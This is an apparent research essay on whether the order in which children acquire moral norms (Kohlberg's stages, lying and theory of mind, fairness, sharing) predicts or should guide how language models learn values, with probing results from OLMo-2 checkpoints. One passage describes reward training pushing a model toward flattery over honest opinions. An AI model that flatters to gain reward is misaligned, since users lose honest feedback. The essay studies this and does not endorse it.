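In Piaget's short sequence, children under about 10 or 11 treat rules as fixed commands from adults or from God, while older children think people can change a rule if everyone agrees. He thought children begin to judge acts by intention rather than by damage at roughly the same age.

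Kohlberg extended the sequence into adolescence by interviewing 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16, about a series of dilemmas. In the best known, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist charges $2,000, ten times what it costs to make, for a drug that might save her. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the money, so he breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg scored each boy's reasons and cared little whether the boy approved of the theft. The answers below paraphrase Crain's account.

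| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | He was wrong, because stealing is against the law and he'll be punished |
| 2 | Serving one's own interests, often through fair deals | He can steal it if he wants her to live, and she may return the favour |
| 3 | Having good motives and caring for people close by | He was right, because a good husband would want to save her |
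| 4 | Keeping society in order | He meant well, but there would be chaos if everyone broke laws for good reasons |
| 5 | Protecting basic rights and making laws democratically | Her right to live comes before property, so a judge should punish him lightly |
| 6 | Following principles that treat everyone impartially | Even the druggist would put life first if he might turn out to be the wife |

People at different stages can reach the same verdict. Those at Stages 1 and 4 may both oppose Heinz's theft because it is illegal, but only those at Stage 4 can explain what laws are for. A child at Stage 1 can also approve of the theft, for instance by saying that Heinz asked first and won't be punished. Kohlberg later stopped scoring Stage 6, partly because hardly anyone reasoned that way consistently. This highest stage, which Endo used as a target for training models, therefore has the least evidence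 behind it.

### Following the same boys for twenty years

Older children score higher on this scale than younger ones, but that doesn't show that any particular child went through the stages in order. To find out, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly. The first two major studies of this kind, published in 1969 and 1973, retested teenagers every three years. Most stayed at the same stage or moved up one, but some seemed to skip a stage and others went backwards. *An Analysis of Kohlberg's “Stage 4 ½” within an Enhanced Framework* (2001) describes the most awkward cases, in which people who had reasoned at Stage 4 later sounded more like Stage 2. That should not happen if each stage preserves the insights of the last.

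Kohlberg responded by revising the scoring manual, which he thought gave too much weight to what people concluded and too little to how they reasoned. Kohlberg, Anne Colby and their colleagues developed a new manual using interviews with seven boys from the original sample, then applied it to 51 others. Each had been retested at least twice, at intervals of three or four years, over 20 years. None skipped a stage, and about 6% showed signs of going backwards. Crain mentions four other longitudinal studies with similar results, although two found more backward movement, up to 15%.

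This is the best evidence for a fixed sequence, and it is fairly strong evidence that people's reasons change in a particular direction. One possible concern is that Kohlberg changed the scoring method because earlier results didn't fit his theory. Testing the new manual on boys whose answers had not been used to develop it partly addresses this concern, but Kohlberg had also revised some of the stage definitions. The sample was also entirely male.

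The study supports an order, but the absence of skipping can't show that people need to master one stage before they can build the next. Across nine dilemmas, people reasoned at their main stage only about two-thirds of the time, so most of them used a mixture of stages. If the mixture shifts gradually upwards, nobody will appear to skip a stage, just as no child grows from 120 to 140 centimetres without passing 130.

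The order is also harder to find when people rate and rank prepared statements about a dilemma instead of producing their own reasons. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein gave a questionnaire of this kind, the Defining Issues Test, to 234 people in three age groups. They were trying to repeat an earlier study that had supported the stage structure, but they found no clear evidence of a specific ordering. Perhaps the sequence appears mainly when people have to put their reasons into words. A defender of Kohlberg could accept this, since producing an argument is a better sign of understanding than recognizing one, but the sequence would then depend partly on what people can express.

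Evidence from other countries mostly favours Kohlberg, at least up to the middle of the scale. *The Moral Development of the Child* summarises a 1985 review of 45 studies in 27 countries, in which John Snarey concluded that the stages up to about Stage 4 could be regarded as universal. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, also judged that the criteria for a strict stage model hold across cultures. However, Crain notes that most cross-cultural studies available by then had compared different people of different ages, so few could directly test whether people skip stages.

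People in different cultures stop at different stages. Most middle-class adults in American cities reach Stage 4, but adults in isolated villages rarely get beyond Stage 3. Kohlberg argued that caring for others and having good motives work very well among people who all know one another, so villagers have little reason to think in terms of a legal system. In this account, the order of the stages stays the same, but how far people get depends on their experience. Another possibility is that the upper stages reflect a particular kind of education. Kohlberg took the idea of justice at Stage 6 from the philosophers Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, and people who have studied such ideas may be more likely to talk that way.

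### Trying to teach reasoning ahead of the sequence

Studies that follow children over time show how their moral reasoning develops without intervention. The closest human counterpart to changing a model's curriculum is an experiment in which a researcher chooses the level of reasoning a child hears next. If children must go through the stages in order, reasoning one stage above their own should help them most. Reasoning two stages above should be too advanced, and reasoning one stage below should help little.

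Elliot Turiel, then a colleague of Kohlberg's, ran the first such experiment in 1966. He identified each child's main stage in an interview, then gave some children advice from one stage below, one stage above or two stages above their own. A control group heard no advice. In a second interview, children who had heard advice from one stage above had changed the most.

This result is much weaker than it sounds. Doornink (1972), in *A test of the effects of reinforcement and cognitive conflict*, points out that the second interview reused situations from the first, so children may have learned what to say about particular stories. Berkowitz, in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion*, found a more basic problem, which is that the children who heard advice from one stage above had hardly advanced at all. The control group had slipped back,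 and Turiel subtracted its change from the experimental group's, so the control group's decline was counted as a gain for the experimental group. The treatment was also a single session, and Turiel later joined in criticising the study.

Later experiments did not settle the matter. Keasey tried to change children's minds with a bare opinion, an opinion backed by reasons from the child's own stage, or an opinion backed by reasons from one stage above. In Doornink's account of this work, all three groups improved their reasoning more than a control group, and the level of the reasons made no difference. Berkowitz's account of the version published in 1973 gives the theory slightly more support. Children who had heard the more advanced reasons did better the next day, but their advantage was gone two weeks later. Tracy and Cross found in 1973 that reasoning from one stage above led to progress,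 especially among children at the lowest two stages. They didn't try any other level, so their result can't show that one stage above is best.

Lawrence Walker ran a stronger test in 1982 with children aged about 10 to 13. Like Turiel, Walker presented reasoning one stage below, one stage above or two stages above the child's own, but checked the results again several weeks later. Reasoning from two stages above worked about as well as reasoning from one stage above, but the children who heard it advanced only to the next stage. Children who heard reasoning from the stage below did not regress.

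Walker's result supports Kohlberg's sequence, since the children seem to have learned the stages in order even when the lessons presented them out of order. If so, a teacher doesn't need to present the stages one at a time, because children will learn the next stage from a more advanced argument. For model training, this would support using the childhood order to predict the order in which models acquire values, but weaken the case for using it as a curriculum.

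Berkowitz shows that adolescents in James Rest's 1973 experiment typically preferred the highest stage of reasoning they heard, which was Stage 6, whether or not they understood it. Later work found that they would even prefer a lower stage if its statements used more elaborate language, so some of them may just have liked arguments that sounded clever. Educators often credit Rest's experiments with a different finding, that people prefer the most advanced reasoning they can understand and can understand one stage above their own. This is a popular explanation for why learners might take only one step.

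Rest's findings on understanding are more useful. Half of the participants understood reasoning from one stage above their own almost perfectly, and the other half didn't understand it at all. Among those who had used a substantial amount of higher-stage reasoning in the first interview, 84% understood statements above their main stage, compared with about 30% of the rest. People apparently best understood reasoning they had already begun to use. This is some evidence for dependence, although a general difference in verbal ability could produce the same pattern.

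Longer programmes suggest that small steps help. Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, led 12 weekly discussions of moral dilemmas with sixth-graders and encouraged arguments from one stage above most of the class. More than half of the pupils moved up a full stage. Attempts to repeat this produced smaller gains, usually a third of a stage or less, but still more than control groups achieved. Berkowitz and two colleagues paired undergraduates for five discussions over about two months. Students developed most when their partner was a third of a stage ahead of them, and less when the gap was two-thirds of a stage or more. These results are evidence about how difficult lessons should be, but they don't address the order in which people learn norms.

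Some psychologists doubted that stages explain much of children's moral development. In a 1963 experiment, Albert Bandura and Frederick McDonald had children who judged stories by the damage done watch an adult who judged by intention, and vice versa. Children moved towards the adult's standard in both directions, including from intention to damage, which Piaget would have called backwards. Doornink describes a repetition by Cowan and colleagues in which the changes lasted for at least two weeks. Kohlberg's defenders can reply that the children copied verdicts without changing how they reasoned. Still, an effect that lasts two weeks is hard to reconcile with the idea that children move only forwards, unless verdicts are very weak evidence of moral development.

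### Moral and conventional rules side by side

Turiel eventually abandoned the single sequence and, with Judith Smetana, Larry Nucci and others, developed a rival account, social domain theory. It divides social rules and choices into three domains: the moral, which covers harm, fairness and rights; the conventional, which covers rules a group could have set differently, such as what to wear to school; and the personal, which covers matters people regard as their own business, such as whom to have as a friend. Nucci and Turiel write in *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education* that morality develops alongside the other two. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Moral Development* describes children as distinguishing the domains from early on.

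Preschoolers treat hitting differently from wearing pyjamas to school, which contradicts Kohlberg's account of where children begin. In his Stage 1, children think an act is wrong because an authority forbids and punishes it. But a child who thought morality was just obedience would have no reason to treat the two acts differently.

Fedra and Schmidt mention further evidence that moral and conventional rules develop in parallel. From around 3, children protest when someone breaks the rules of a simple game, and they begin to protest at harm at about the same age. In another experiment, 4-year-olds protested more at a moral transgression when the person had acted freely than when the person had been constrained. When someone broke a convention, the children tended to give more weight to the outcome. The same child can therefore use what Piaget took to be the more mature standard for one kind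 of rule and the less mature standard for another, which is a problem for the idea that a stage is a general way of thinking.

Kohlberg's defenders can reasonably reply that he studied how people justify their judgements, and a 4-year-old who knows that hitting is different from breaking a rule about pyjamas may be unable to explain why. His sequence also covers adolescents and adults, who have to decide what to do when a law conflicts with a right. A child who distinguishes the two kinds of rule at 4 could still say at 14 that Heinz should obey the law. On this view, domain theory is right about early childhood, and Kohlberg's sequence describes what happens later.

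The reply works only if justifications lag behind judgements, possibly by many years. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* gives an example at the other end of the scale. Kohlberg placed the ability to justify a judgement by asking "What if everyone did that?" at Stage 6. Researchers gave children aged 4 to 11 stories that tested whether they already judged this way, without requiring them to state the principle. The children's judgements followed a pattern comparable to adults'. If young children can use the reasoning of the final stage, at least in simple cases, the six stages are not an order in which people first become capable of different kinds of moral thought.

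If domain theory is right, children develop moral and conventional understanding side by side. A child may learn a particular moral rule before a particular convention, but neither domain as a whole comes first. The theory does not rule out an order within the moral domain, such as between harm and fairness. But development within a domain need not move steadily in one direction. Nucci and Turiel report a U-shaped pattern in some moral choices, in which the youngest and oldest participants resembled each other more than they resembled those in between.

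### Sharing across societies

Children in different societies don't all end up with the same norms, which makes a fixed order among norms harder to defend. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) notes that most societies prohibit killing and assault and encourage sharing and helping. But societies differ widely in how much they expect people to help and how much harm they tolerate, especially to women and outsiders. Heyes also cites evidence that children's fairness norms differ between cultures by age 9.

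Bailey House and colleagues examined how these differences emerge in a 2013 study of 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults in six societies, ranging from foragers and herders to city dwellers. When sharing required a sacrifice, children in all six societies shared less as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged as children moved towards the behavior of the adults around them. When sharing required no sacrifice, it became steadily more common with age and differed little between societies.

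The early decline is surprising, because children in the Boston and Swiss experiments shared more as they got older. The decline suggests that equal sharing at 7 or 8 is a local result rather than a milestone all children reach. The seven-society study of unequal sweets suggested the same.

Children's moral development may still follow a regular order. In a 2020 study of eight societies, House and colleagues found that children in all eight became more responsive to new norms at a similar age, in middle childhood, just as their sharing began to differ between societies. Children all over the world may therefore become able to adopt local norms at about the same age, even though the norms themselves differ. If so, a developer could infer when a learner becomes ready to follow norms, but not which norm to teach first.

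### What Kohlberg's sequence puts in order

The premise that moral development follows a regular order has decent support if it refers to how people justify their moral judgments. These justifications seem to change in much the same order in many countries, from Kohlberg's Stage 1 to about Stage 4, and few people go backwards. But the stages do not put harm, fairness and honesty in any order, and by Kohlberg's own account they could not.

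When critics objected that cultures teach different morals, Kohlberg answered that the stages describe how people reason, not what they believe. Crain gives the example of two children from different cultures. The first thinks it is wrong to fight after an insult because you will be punished, and the second thinks it is fine because you won't be. Both are at Stage 1. Years later, the first says that constant fighting would lead to anarchy, and the second says that society would break down if nobody defended their honour. Both have reached Stage 4 but still disagree about whether fighting is wrong.

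The same is true of honesty. One of Kohlberg's interview questions is why people should keep a promise. At Stage 1, children talk about obeying rules, and at Stage 2 they say that you might need a favour from the same person one day. They accept the norm at both stages, and only their reasons differ. So even if Kohlberg's sequence were fully confirmed, we would not know whether children acquire honesty before or after fairness.

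Someone sympathetic to Kohlberg could argue that developers should focus on a model's reasons for following norms. A child who tells the truth only for fear of punishment will probably lie when nobody is watching, and a model that has learned honesty for an equally narrow reason may also fail in unfamiliar situations. This is a good argument for teaching reasons along with norms. But following Kohlberg's order would mean starting with fear of punishment and self-interest, which few developers would choose, and Walker's experiment suggests that learners can benefit from better reasons without hearing the intermediate ones first.

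The case that each stage depends on the one before it is weaker than the case that children reach the stages in a regular order. Part of the dependence is true by definition. Someone reasoning about Heinz at Stage 4 acknowledges his good motives but puts the social order first, which requires understanding what good motives are. A model would need that understanding too, but it could acquire everything Stage 4 reasoning requires at once from mixed text. The definition doesn't require a separate period in which only good motives matter.

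The remainder of the case depends on experiments such as Rest's, which don't establish what abilities later reasoning requires. Crain reports that children seem to reach Stage 2 only after making equivalent progress in logical thinking and in understanding other people's points of view. Moral reasoning may therefore develop in order largely because these more general abilities do, and learning one moral lesson need not require having learned the one before it.

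## What causes the order in children, and which causes a model shares

Children condemn hitting years before they share equally, and they learn to lie years before they reliably resist lying when it benefits them. At least four things could produce these gaps. One ability may require another, the brain may need time to grow, parents may stress some rules sooner than others, and following some norms may mean giving up more. All four probably operate at once, but a language model is much more likely to share some of them than others.

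### Prerequisites

Lying is the best-tested case. To deceive someone, a child seems to need theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own thoughts and wishes and, in particular, can believe something false. In one standard test, a child finds that a pencil box doesn't contain pencils, then says what somebody who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. In early experiments, older preschoolers passed such tests and younger ones consistently failed, but in later experiments some 3-year-olds succeeded. *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development* (2001) pooled 178 studies to resolve this conflict.

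Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues taught this understanding to honest children in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the game they used. A child hid a candy under one of two cups, and the experimenter asked where it was and looked wherever the child pointed. The child could win only by pointing to the empty cup. Ding and colleagues selected 42 children, aged about 3, who had told the truth in all ten rounds. Some then trained for six sessions on tasks like the pencil box, while the others practised reasoning about quantities. Afterwards the first group lied more than the second, and the difference lasted at least 30 days.

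The experiment by Ding's team is unusually good evidence of a cause, because the experimenters changed one thing and the children's behavior changed as a result. But it doesn't show that understanding beliefs is a prerequisite for lying, something children can't lie without. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* that Ding's team repeated the game on six consecutive days after the training, and that children in both groups lied more and more. The untrained children learned more slowly, but they did so without any lessons about beliefs, perhaps because they kept losing the candy when they pointed honestly.

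*A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* gives a stronger reason for doubt. Its researchers played a similar game with 97 children, first at an average age of 46 months and then twice more over eight months. At the start, only about one child in ten passed a false-belief test, yet the children lied in 4.55 of ten rounds on average. Even if every child who passed had lied every time, more than a third of the group must have failed the test and still lied at least once. Later lying was predicted by the simpler understanding that another person may want something different from you, but not by understanding false belief.

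Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, found the opposite in 104 children averaging 54 months old. Those who understood false belief earlier lied more later, even after allowing for self-control, and lying did not predict later understanding. Perhaps younger children can tell simple lies by knowing what the other player wants, and need to understand beliefs only when lies become more elaborate.

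Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, found a correlation of .23 between lying and theory of mind across 81 studies and 7,826 children, so differences in theory of mind account for only about 5% of the variation in lying. Theory of mind could be a prerequisite for lying and still correlate weakly with it, since a child who is able to lie doesn't have to. Understanding false belief seems to help children lie but isn't strictly necessary for the simplest lies.

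There is less reason to think that fairness requires a grasp of harm. In an experiment that Surian and colleagues describe, 10-month-olds who had watched someone help expected that person to divide things fairly, but not if they had watched the person hinder. In another experiment, how someone divided things influenced whether infants expected them to help or hinder. Infants may treat both as signs of good or bad character, which we would not expect if they had to master one before starting on the other.

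### Maturation

Some abilities may have to wait for the brain to develop. The usual candidate is executive function, which includes holding back impulses and keeping information in mind. A child with little self-control might sincerely believe in equal sharing and still keep the stickers.

Maturation is also hard to separate from prerequisites. The 2014 meta-analysis *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* found that early executive function predicts later understanding of false belief, but not the reverse. A child may therefore be late to understand false belief because executive function was late to develop.

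Brain injuries provide more dramatic evidence. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, had been damaged before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. Both had normal intelligence, stable homes and well-adjusted siblings, but they grew up to steal, lie frequently and attack people without showing remorse. They reasoned about Kohlberg's dilemmas mainly in terms of how to avoid punishment. People who suffer similar damage as adults also make bad decisions, but they can usually still explain the rules and rarely steal or turn violent.

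Two cases are very few, but a later study by the same research group compared injuries at different ages. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) describes how patients judged 50 scenarios. Those who had damaged this region in childhood were more willing to approve of selfish acts, such as harming an annoying boss, and those injured before the age of 5 approved most often. Patients injured between the ages of 30 and 60 answered much like healthy people. The patients injured in early childhood still cared about others to some extent, since they were as likely as anyone to approve of lying to save people from harm.

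These patients seem to have lost the ability to learn from other people's reactions, so their cases don't establish that brain growth sets a timetable for morality. The Iowa researchers suggest that this brain region helps a child who grabs a toy learn from the other child's response, and that adults can keep such lessons even if the region is damaged later. This is evidence about when learning can happen, but not about which norm comes first, because the two patients in the 1999 study had trouble with violence, theft and lying alike.

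### Input

Parents don't teach every rule at once. In 1993 Heidi Gralinski and Claire Kopp reported that the first rules mothers set for children between about 1 and 4 were mostly about safety, with some about property and the treatment of other people. Rules about family routines and self-care came later. Smetana, Kochanska and Chuang (2000), in *Mothers' Conceptions of Everyday Rules for Young Toddlers*, found a similar pattern, in which mothers added rules about conventions as the children got older. Toddlers also obeyed the rules about safety, property and other people more often than the rest.

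Parents may also convey that some rules matter more than others. *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* proposes that children notice when a mother holds them back, says no and refuses to compromise, rather than distracting or comforting them. If so, children could learn from their parents' reactions that hitting is especially serious.

Parents teach rules in an order similar to the one in which children acquire norms, but they may be responding to that order rather than causing it. Parents talk to toddlers about biting and hitting because toddlers bite and hit. Few parents would lecture a 1-year-old about honesty, because a 1-year-old can't lie.

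Heyes makes a broader case for learning, arguing that children learn how to think about norms as well as what the norms are. At first they comply through ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, a child who gets a hug for handing over a toy becomes more likely to hand over toys. Explicit rules gain influence in middle childhood, and children learn them largely by talking with other people.

Several findings that Heyes cites fit this account. Among people aged 5 to 86, scores on Kohlberg's tests rise with years of formal education. Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story, but they can find it when they explain the story to an adult. Chinese children begin to favour people they have seen helping others at about 3, and German children only at about 5. Even the age at which children understand false belief varies. On Nguna Island in Vanuatu, 38% of 12- to 14-year-olds failed a test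 that American children typically pass at 4 or 5. Lying probably doesn't require whatever that test measures, because it is hard to believe that more than a third of those children are unable to lie.

Surian and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that infants may have an innate core concept of justice. Heyes replies to such arguments that an early ability is evidence of innateness only if the child had too little opportunity to learn it. Four-month-olds have had little time to learn how food is divided, so the finding that they favour fair distributors would be the hardest for Heyes to explain, if it holds up.

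### Cost

A child can avoid hitting anyone without giving anything up, but sharing stickers always leaves the child with fewer. Honesty usually requires no sacrifice until the truth is inconvenient. The differences Bailey House found between societies also appeared mainly when sharing required a sacrifice.

Temptation can also make children's predictions about their own behavior unreliable. According to *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, 4- and 5-year-olds may predict that they won't lie when only they would benefit, but often do once the reward is within reach. Their predictions were more accurate when a lie would also benefit someone else. The researchers suspect that children hide their real intentions because they know people condemn selfish lies, so the prediction itself may be slightly dishonest. In Smith and colleagues' sticker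 study, by contrast, young children admitted they would keep more than half the stickers.

The sacrifice involved in behaving well is a good explanation for why children's conduct lags behind their judgement. But it doesn't explain well why they might begin to condemn hitting, unfairness and lying at different ages, because condemning someone else requires no sacrifice.

### What carries over to a model

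Logical prerequisites are the most likely to apply to models too, because they follow from the norm itself. Anything that can tell a lie from an honest mistake, for example, has to keep track of both what is true and what the speaker believes. A prerequisite that exists only because children's memory or attention is limited may not apply to a model.

Maturation has no evident counterpart in a model. A model normally keeps the same architecture and number of parameters throughout training, and no part of it comes into use only after several years. Its abilities improve through training, so a change in the data could speed up or slow down that improvement. Developers also choose the schedule on which the learning rate falls, though the fall may resemble a brain becoming less flexible with age. The closest parallel is with the early brain injuries, since some neural networks also have critical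 periods.

The trainer chooses the model's input. Even when the text is shuffled, some norms come up more often than others, and a model may learn those first.

Children also learn from reactions to their own behavior, which a model in pretraining cannot do, however its text is ordered. A toddler who bites someone gets a reaction to that bite, whereas the model only reads about other people's bad behavior. It receives rewards for its own outputs only later, in reinforcement learning. In Heyes's account, children first learn to comply through rewards and then learn to talk about rules. Models typically learn these in the reverse order. Heyes thinks that explicit rules make sense to children partly because they explain feelings and habits the children already have. If those existing feelings and habits are essential, a model might learn to discuss norms fluently without tending to follow them.

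Pretraining involves no sacrifice, since predicting a sentence about giving away three stickers takes no more computation than predicting one about keeping them. In reinforcement learning, however, a model can lose reward for following a norm. If the people who rate its answers prefer flattery, an honest opinion of a bad poem earns a lower reward, and training makes honest opinions rarer. A child can learn to accept a loss for the sake of a norm, but reward training tends to eliminate behavior that loses reward, unless developers change what they reward.

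The causes therefore have different consequences for the two uses of childhood evidence.

| Cause | Predicting a model's order | Choosing what to teach first |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | Expect the required ability before the norm | Teach the ability first if the model lacks it |
| Maturation | Disregard delays that come from brain growth | No reason to wait |
| Input | Look at how often text discusses each norm | The childhood order is one option among many |
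| Cost | Expect problems where rewards conflict with a norm | Correct the rewards before reordering the lessons |

### An example: honesty and false belief

Norms of honesty may come late in children because children must first understand false belief. Ding's experiment is the obvious support for this, but its training made children less honest by helping them to lie. Adults' disapproval may teach children not to lie only after they have begun lying. If so, children would first understand beliefs, then tell lies, then get into trouble, and finally learn the norm.

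A model would show the same delay only if it judged lies by what the speaker believes. It might instead learn a shortcut, such as disapproving whenever the word "lied" appears. Researchers could check this with a story that avoids such words. In one such story, Mia thinks the shop is closed but tells Tom it is open, hoping to waste his time. The shop is in fact open, so Mia has tried to deceive Tom by saying something true. A model that only compares statements with facts, or only reacts to certain words, would find nothing wrong.

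The ability to represent beliefs would also have to develop late in training, after whatever the model needs to judge harm and fairness. If the model could follow stories about beliefs as soon as it could follow any story, there would be no such delay.

Finally, the delay would have to come from the missing ability and not from a shortage of text about honesty. Researchers could test this with a version of Ding's experiment, using two copies of a model. Early in training, one copy would get extra text about who knows what, without any lies or moral judgements, and the other would get an equal amount of text about quantities. If the first copy learned to judge lies sooner than the second, but not hitting, this would be good evidence that judging lies depends on understanding who knows what.

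A delay in the model's own conduct would also require the model to tell lies itself and receive some response to them, which doesn't happen in pretraining.

Even if all of this were true, it would imply only that developers should not expect much from lessons about deception until the model can represent beliefs. Current assistants can already represent beliefs by the time post-training begins, so this prerequisite gives no reason to teach honesty before or after fairness during post-training.

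Teaching children about other people's minds also doesn't necessarily make them more honest. Gao and colleagues studied 66 children aged 9 and 10 who had told the truth about a disappointing gift. Those given four weekly lessons on what characters in stories were thinking became more likely than a control group to tell a polite lie about such a gift. The effect had disappeared six months later. In both this experiment and the candy game, children who learned more about minds lied more, although the lies about the gift were kinder.

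### Whether human development is evidence about AI alignment

These comparisons are part of a wider dispute. In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who research alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to), argued that their field was neglecting people, the only known general intelligences that have values. One of their examples was a thought experiment about building an AI that wants to produce diamonds, which theorists had approached through idealised mathematical agents. They pointed out that some people do care about diamonds, and that something in their genes and experience must have caused this. That explanation must exist, even if it is hard to find, whereas a speculative design may never work.

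Supporters of this view add that evolution could not have specified most human values directly. No gene contains a list of a person's relatives, yet most people come to love their own families. Evolution shaped a learning process that produces these values within a single lifetime. If researchers understood that process, they might be able to adapt it for AI models.

Critics doubt that a process like human moral development would work for AI. People have roughly similar amounts of power, which gives them a reason to get along, and they often treat weaker creatures such as animals badly. Supporters answer that parents love children who are much weaker than they are, and that some people give up meat for the sake of animals. But parental love may rely on instincts that an AI would lack. Supporters reply that aircraft use some of the same principles as birds without having evolved. This comparison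 is fair, but it helps only once somebody has identified the equivalent principles in moral development.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, puts more weight on the innate part. He thinks much of the brain learns from scratch, but the hypothalamus and brainstem steer that learning with built-in drives, including social ones such as compassion and the desire for approval. An AI that learned in a similar way but lacked those drives would not become kind just because someone raised it well.

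The patients with early brain injuries fit this view. They grew up in ordinary families with siblings who turned out well, so a lack of moral lessons is unlikely to be the explanation. Even Heyes, who attributes much less to genes than most evolutionary accounts do, accepts that humans inherit a tendency to attend to faces and voices and an increased sensitivity to social rewards. Without that sensitivity, a child would learn little from rewards such as smiles.

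The two sides partly agree. Turner and Pope accept that people may have special features without which they would develop completely different values, and say that this would be important to know. Byrnes also wants to study people, hoping to understand their social drives well enough to build something similar. They disagree mainly about how much experience could achieve with only crude rewards to guide it.

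Neither position fully describes language models. Byrnes is mostly concerned with future systems that learn from rewards as a brain does. A language model begins by imitating text from people who already have social drives, so it might pick up considerate behavior without the drives. This is a reason for some optimism about pretraining, but it is less reassuring once reinforcement learning rewards other behavior.

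Neither position gives much support to copying the childhood order. Turner and Pope reject the inference that whatever works for humans will probably work for AI, because they want to know the mechanism first. In the discussion of *alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, one participant objects that the behavior people evolve or learn early is very far from the hard part of human alignment, and that nobody proposes using children to supervise AI. A 4-year-old who has stopped hitting is still far from trustworthy with power. One possible defense of the childhood order, that the later virtues are built on the early ones, repeats the premise of dependence. The best experimental support for that premise is evidence that 3-year-olds can learn to lie about candy.

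## The order in which language models come to represent moral distinctions

If some of the causes of the childhood order also apply to models, models might learn moral distinctions in a similar order even when their training text is shuffled. Researchers can check this directly because a few developers publish checkpoints from throughout a training run. They can test each checkpoint as often as they like without affecting what the model learns next, which isn't possible with a young child.

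### Moral words and moral meaning

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. The checkpoints were taken every 1,000 steps, from before training began to step 36,000. By then the model had been trained on about 76 billion tokens, roughly 3.5% of its final total.

At each checkpoint, linear probes were tested on whether they could tell apart two nearly identical sentences. The basic moral test used 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A probe can pass this test by detecting the word "betrayed" alone. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote another 200 pairs in which the moral meaning depends on how words combine. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. In another, a judge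 accepts a gift to free a prisoner who is either innocent or guilty.

The table shows when the probes' average accuracy first reached 70% (guessing would give 50%). The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier based only on which words a sentence contains, without using the model.

| Distinction | Example | Step at which probes reached 70% | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
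| Moral or neutral word | betrayed / greeted | 1,000 | 86% |
| Positive or negative word | excellent / terrible food | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning from combined words | lied to protect / lied to humiliate | 5,000 | 63% |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | handed the finished report / handed finished the report | 6,000 | 59% |

Moral words became distinguishable after about 2 billion tokens of training, and moral meaning that depends on combinations of words took about five times as long. The timing of the latter ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000, depending on which sentences Reblitz-Richardson set aside for testing.

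The last column suggests that vocabulary may explain this order. The probes succeeded sooner when the sentences were easier to tell apart by vocabulary, so the dates alone can't show when the model began to represent moral meaning. In a stricter test, the probe was trained on three kinds of sentence pair and tested on a fourth, which shared almost none of the words that distinguished the others. The probe scored 85% on the finished model, compared with 60% for the classifier that uses only words. Among the early checkpoints, its accuracy passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. The model therefore represents moral meaning beyond vocabulary and starts to do so early in training, but how far meaning lags behind vocabulary depends on the test.

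This looks a little like children's moral development, since children condemn damage before they give full weight to intentions, and a protective lie differs from a cruel one only in its motive. But only a quarter of the 200 pairs depend on motive, and the dates are for the whole set. Combining several words is also harder than recognizing one, and the probes took longest to pass the grammar test, which has nothing to do with morality.

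### What a probe can show

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a distinction, but not that the model uses it to judge or act, let alone that it prefers good conduct. A model trained to predict text has to represent cruelty just to continue a story about a cruel person. At step 1,000, the probes also could not yet reliably distinguish a correct sentence from one with its words in the wrong order. A model at that point has learned something about the word "betrayed" but probably not much about who betrayed whom.

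Probes can also be equally accurate on two models when one represents the distinction less robustly. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the checkpoint from step 1,000 separately on three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Charles Darwin as a comparison. The probes' best accuracy was 74% or 75% on all three resulting models. But when Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations, the probes failed at the lowest noise level on the model trained on repeated statements.

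This raises a concern about a curriculum that starts with simple definitions of honesty, since a model may memorise their wording and learn little else. The evidence is thin, though, because Reblitz-Richardson did only one training run on each text. The gap between statements and fables was also barely large enough to rule out chance after adjusting for differences in the overall size of the activations.

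### Harm, fairness and the other foundations

The 240 basic pairs cover six categories from moral foundations theory, which Ramezani and colleagues also used to sort children's words. The categories are care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, each paired with its violation, such as care with harm. By step 3,000, the probes for all six had scored 100% in at least one layer of the model.

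Reblitz-Richardson treats the apparent order in the results as noise. Authority came first, at step 1,000, followed by care and fairness at step 2,000 and the other three at step 3,000. This order would fit Kohlberg's theory in that obedience comes first, but each test had only 16 sentences. At step 1,000, the probe for care classified 14 correctly and the probe for fairness 12, a difference of two sentences. The fairness probe had also classified 12 correctly before the model had learned anything. A companion paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), adds that even a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

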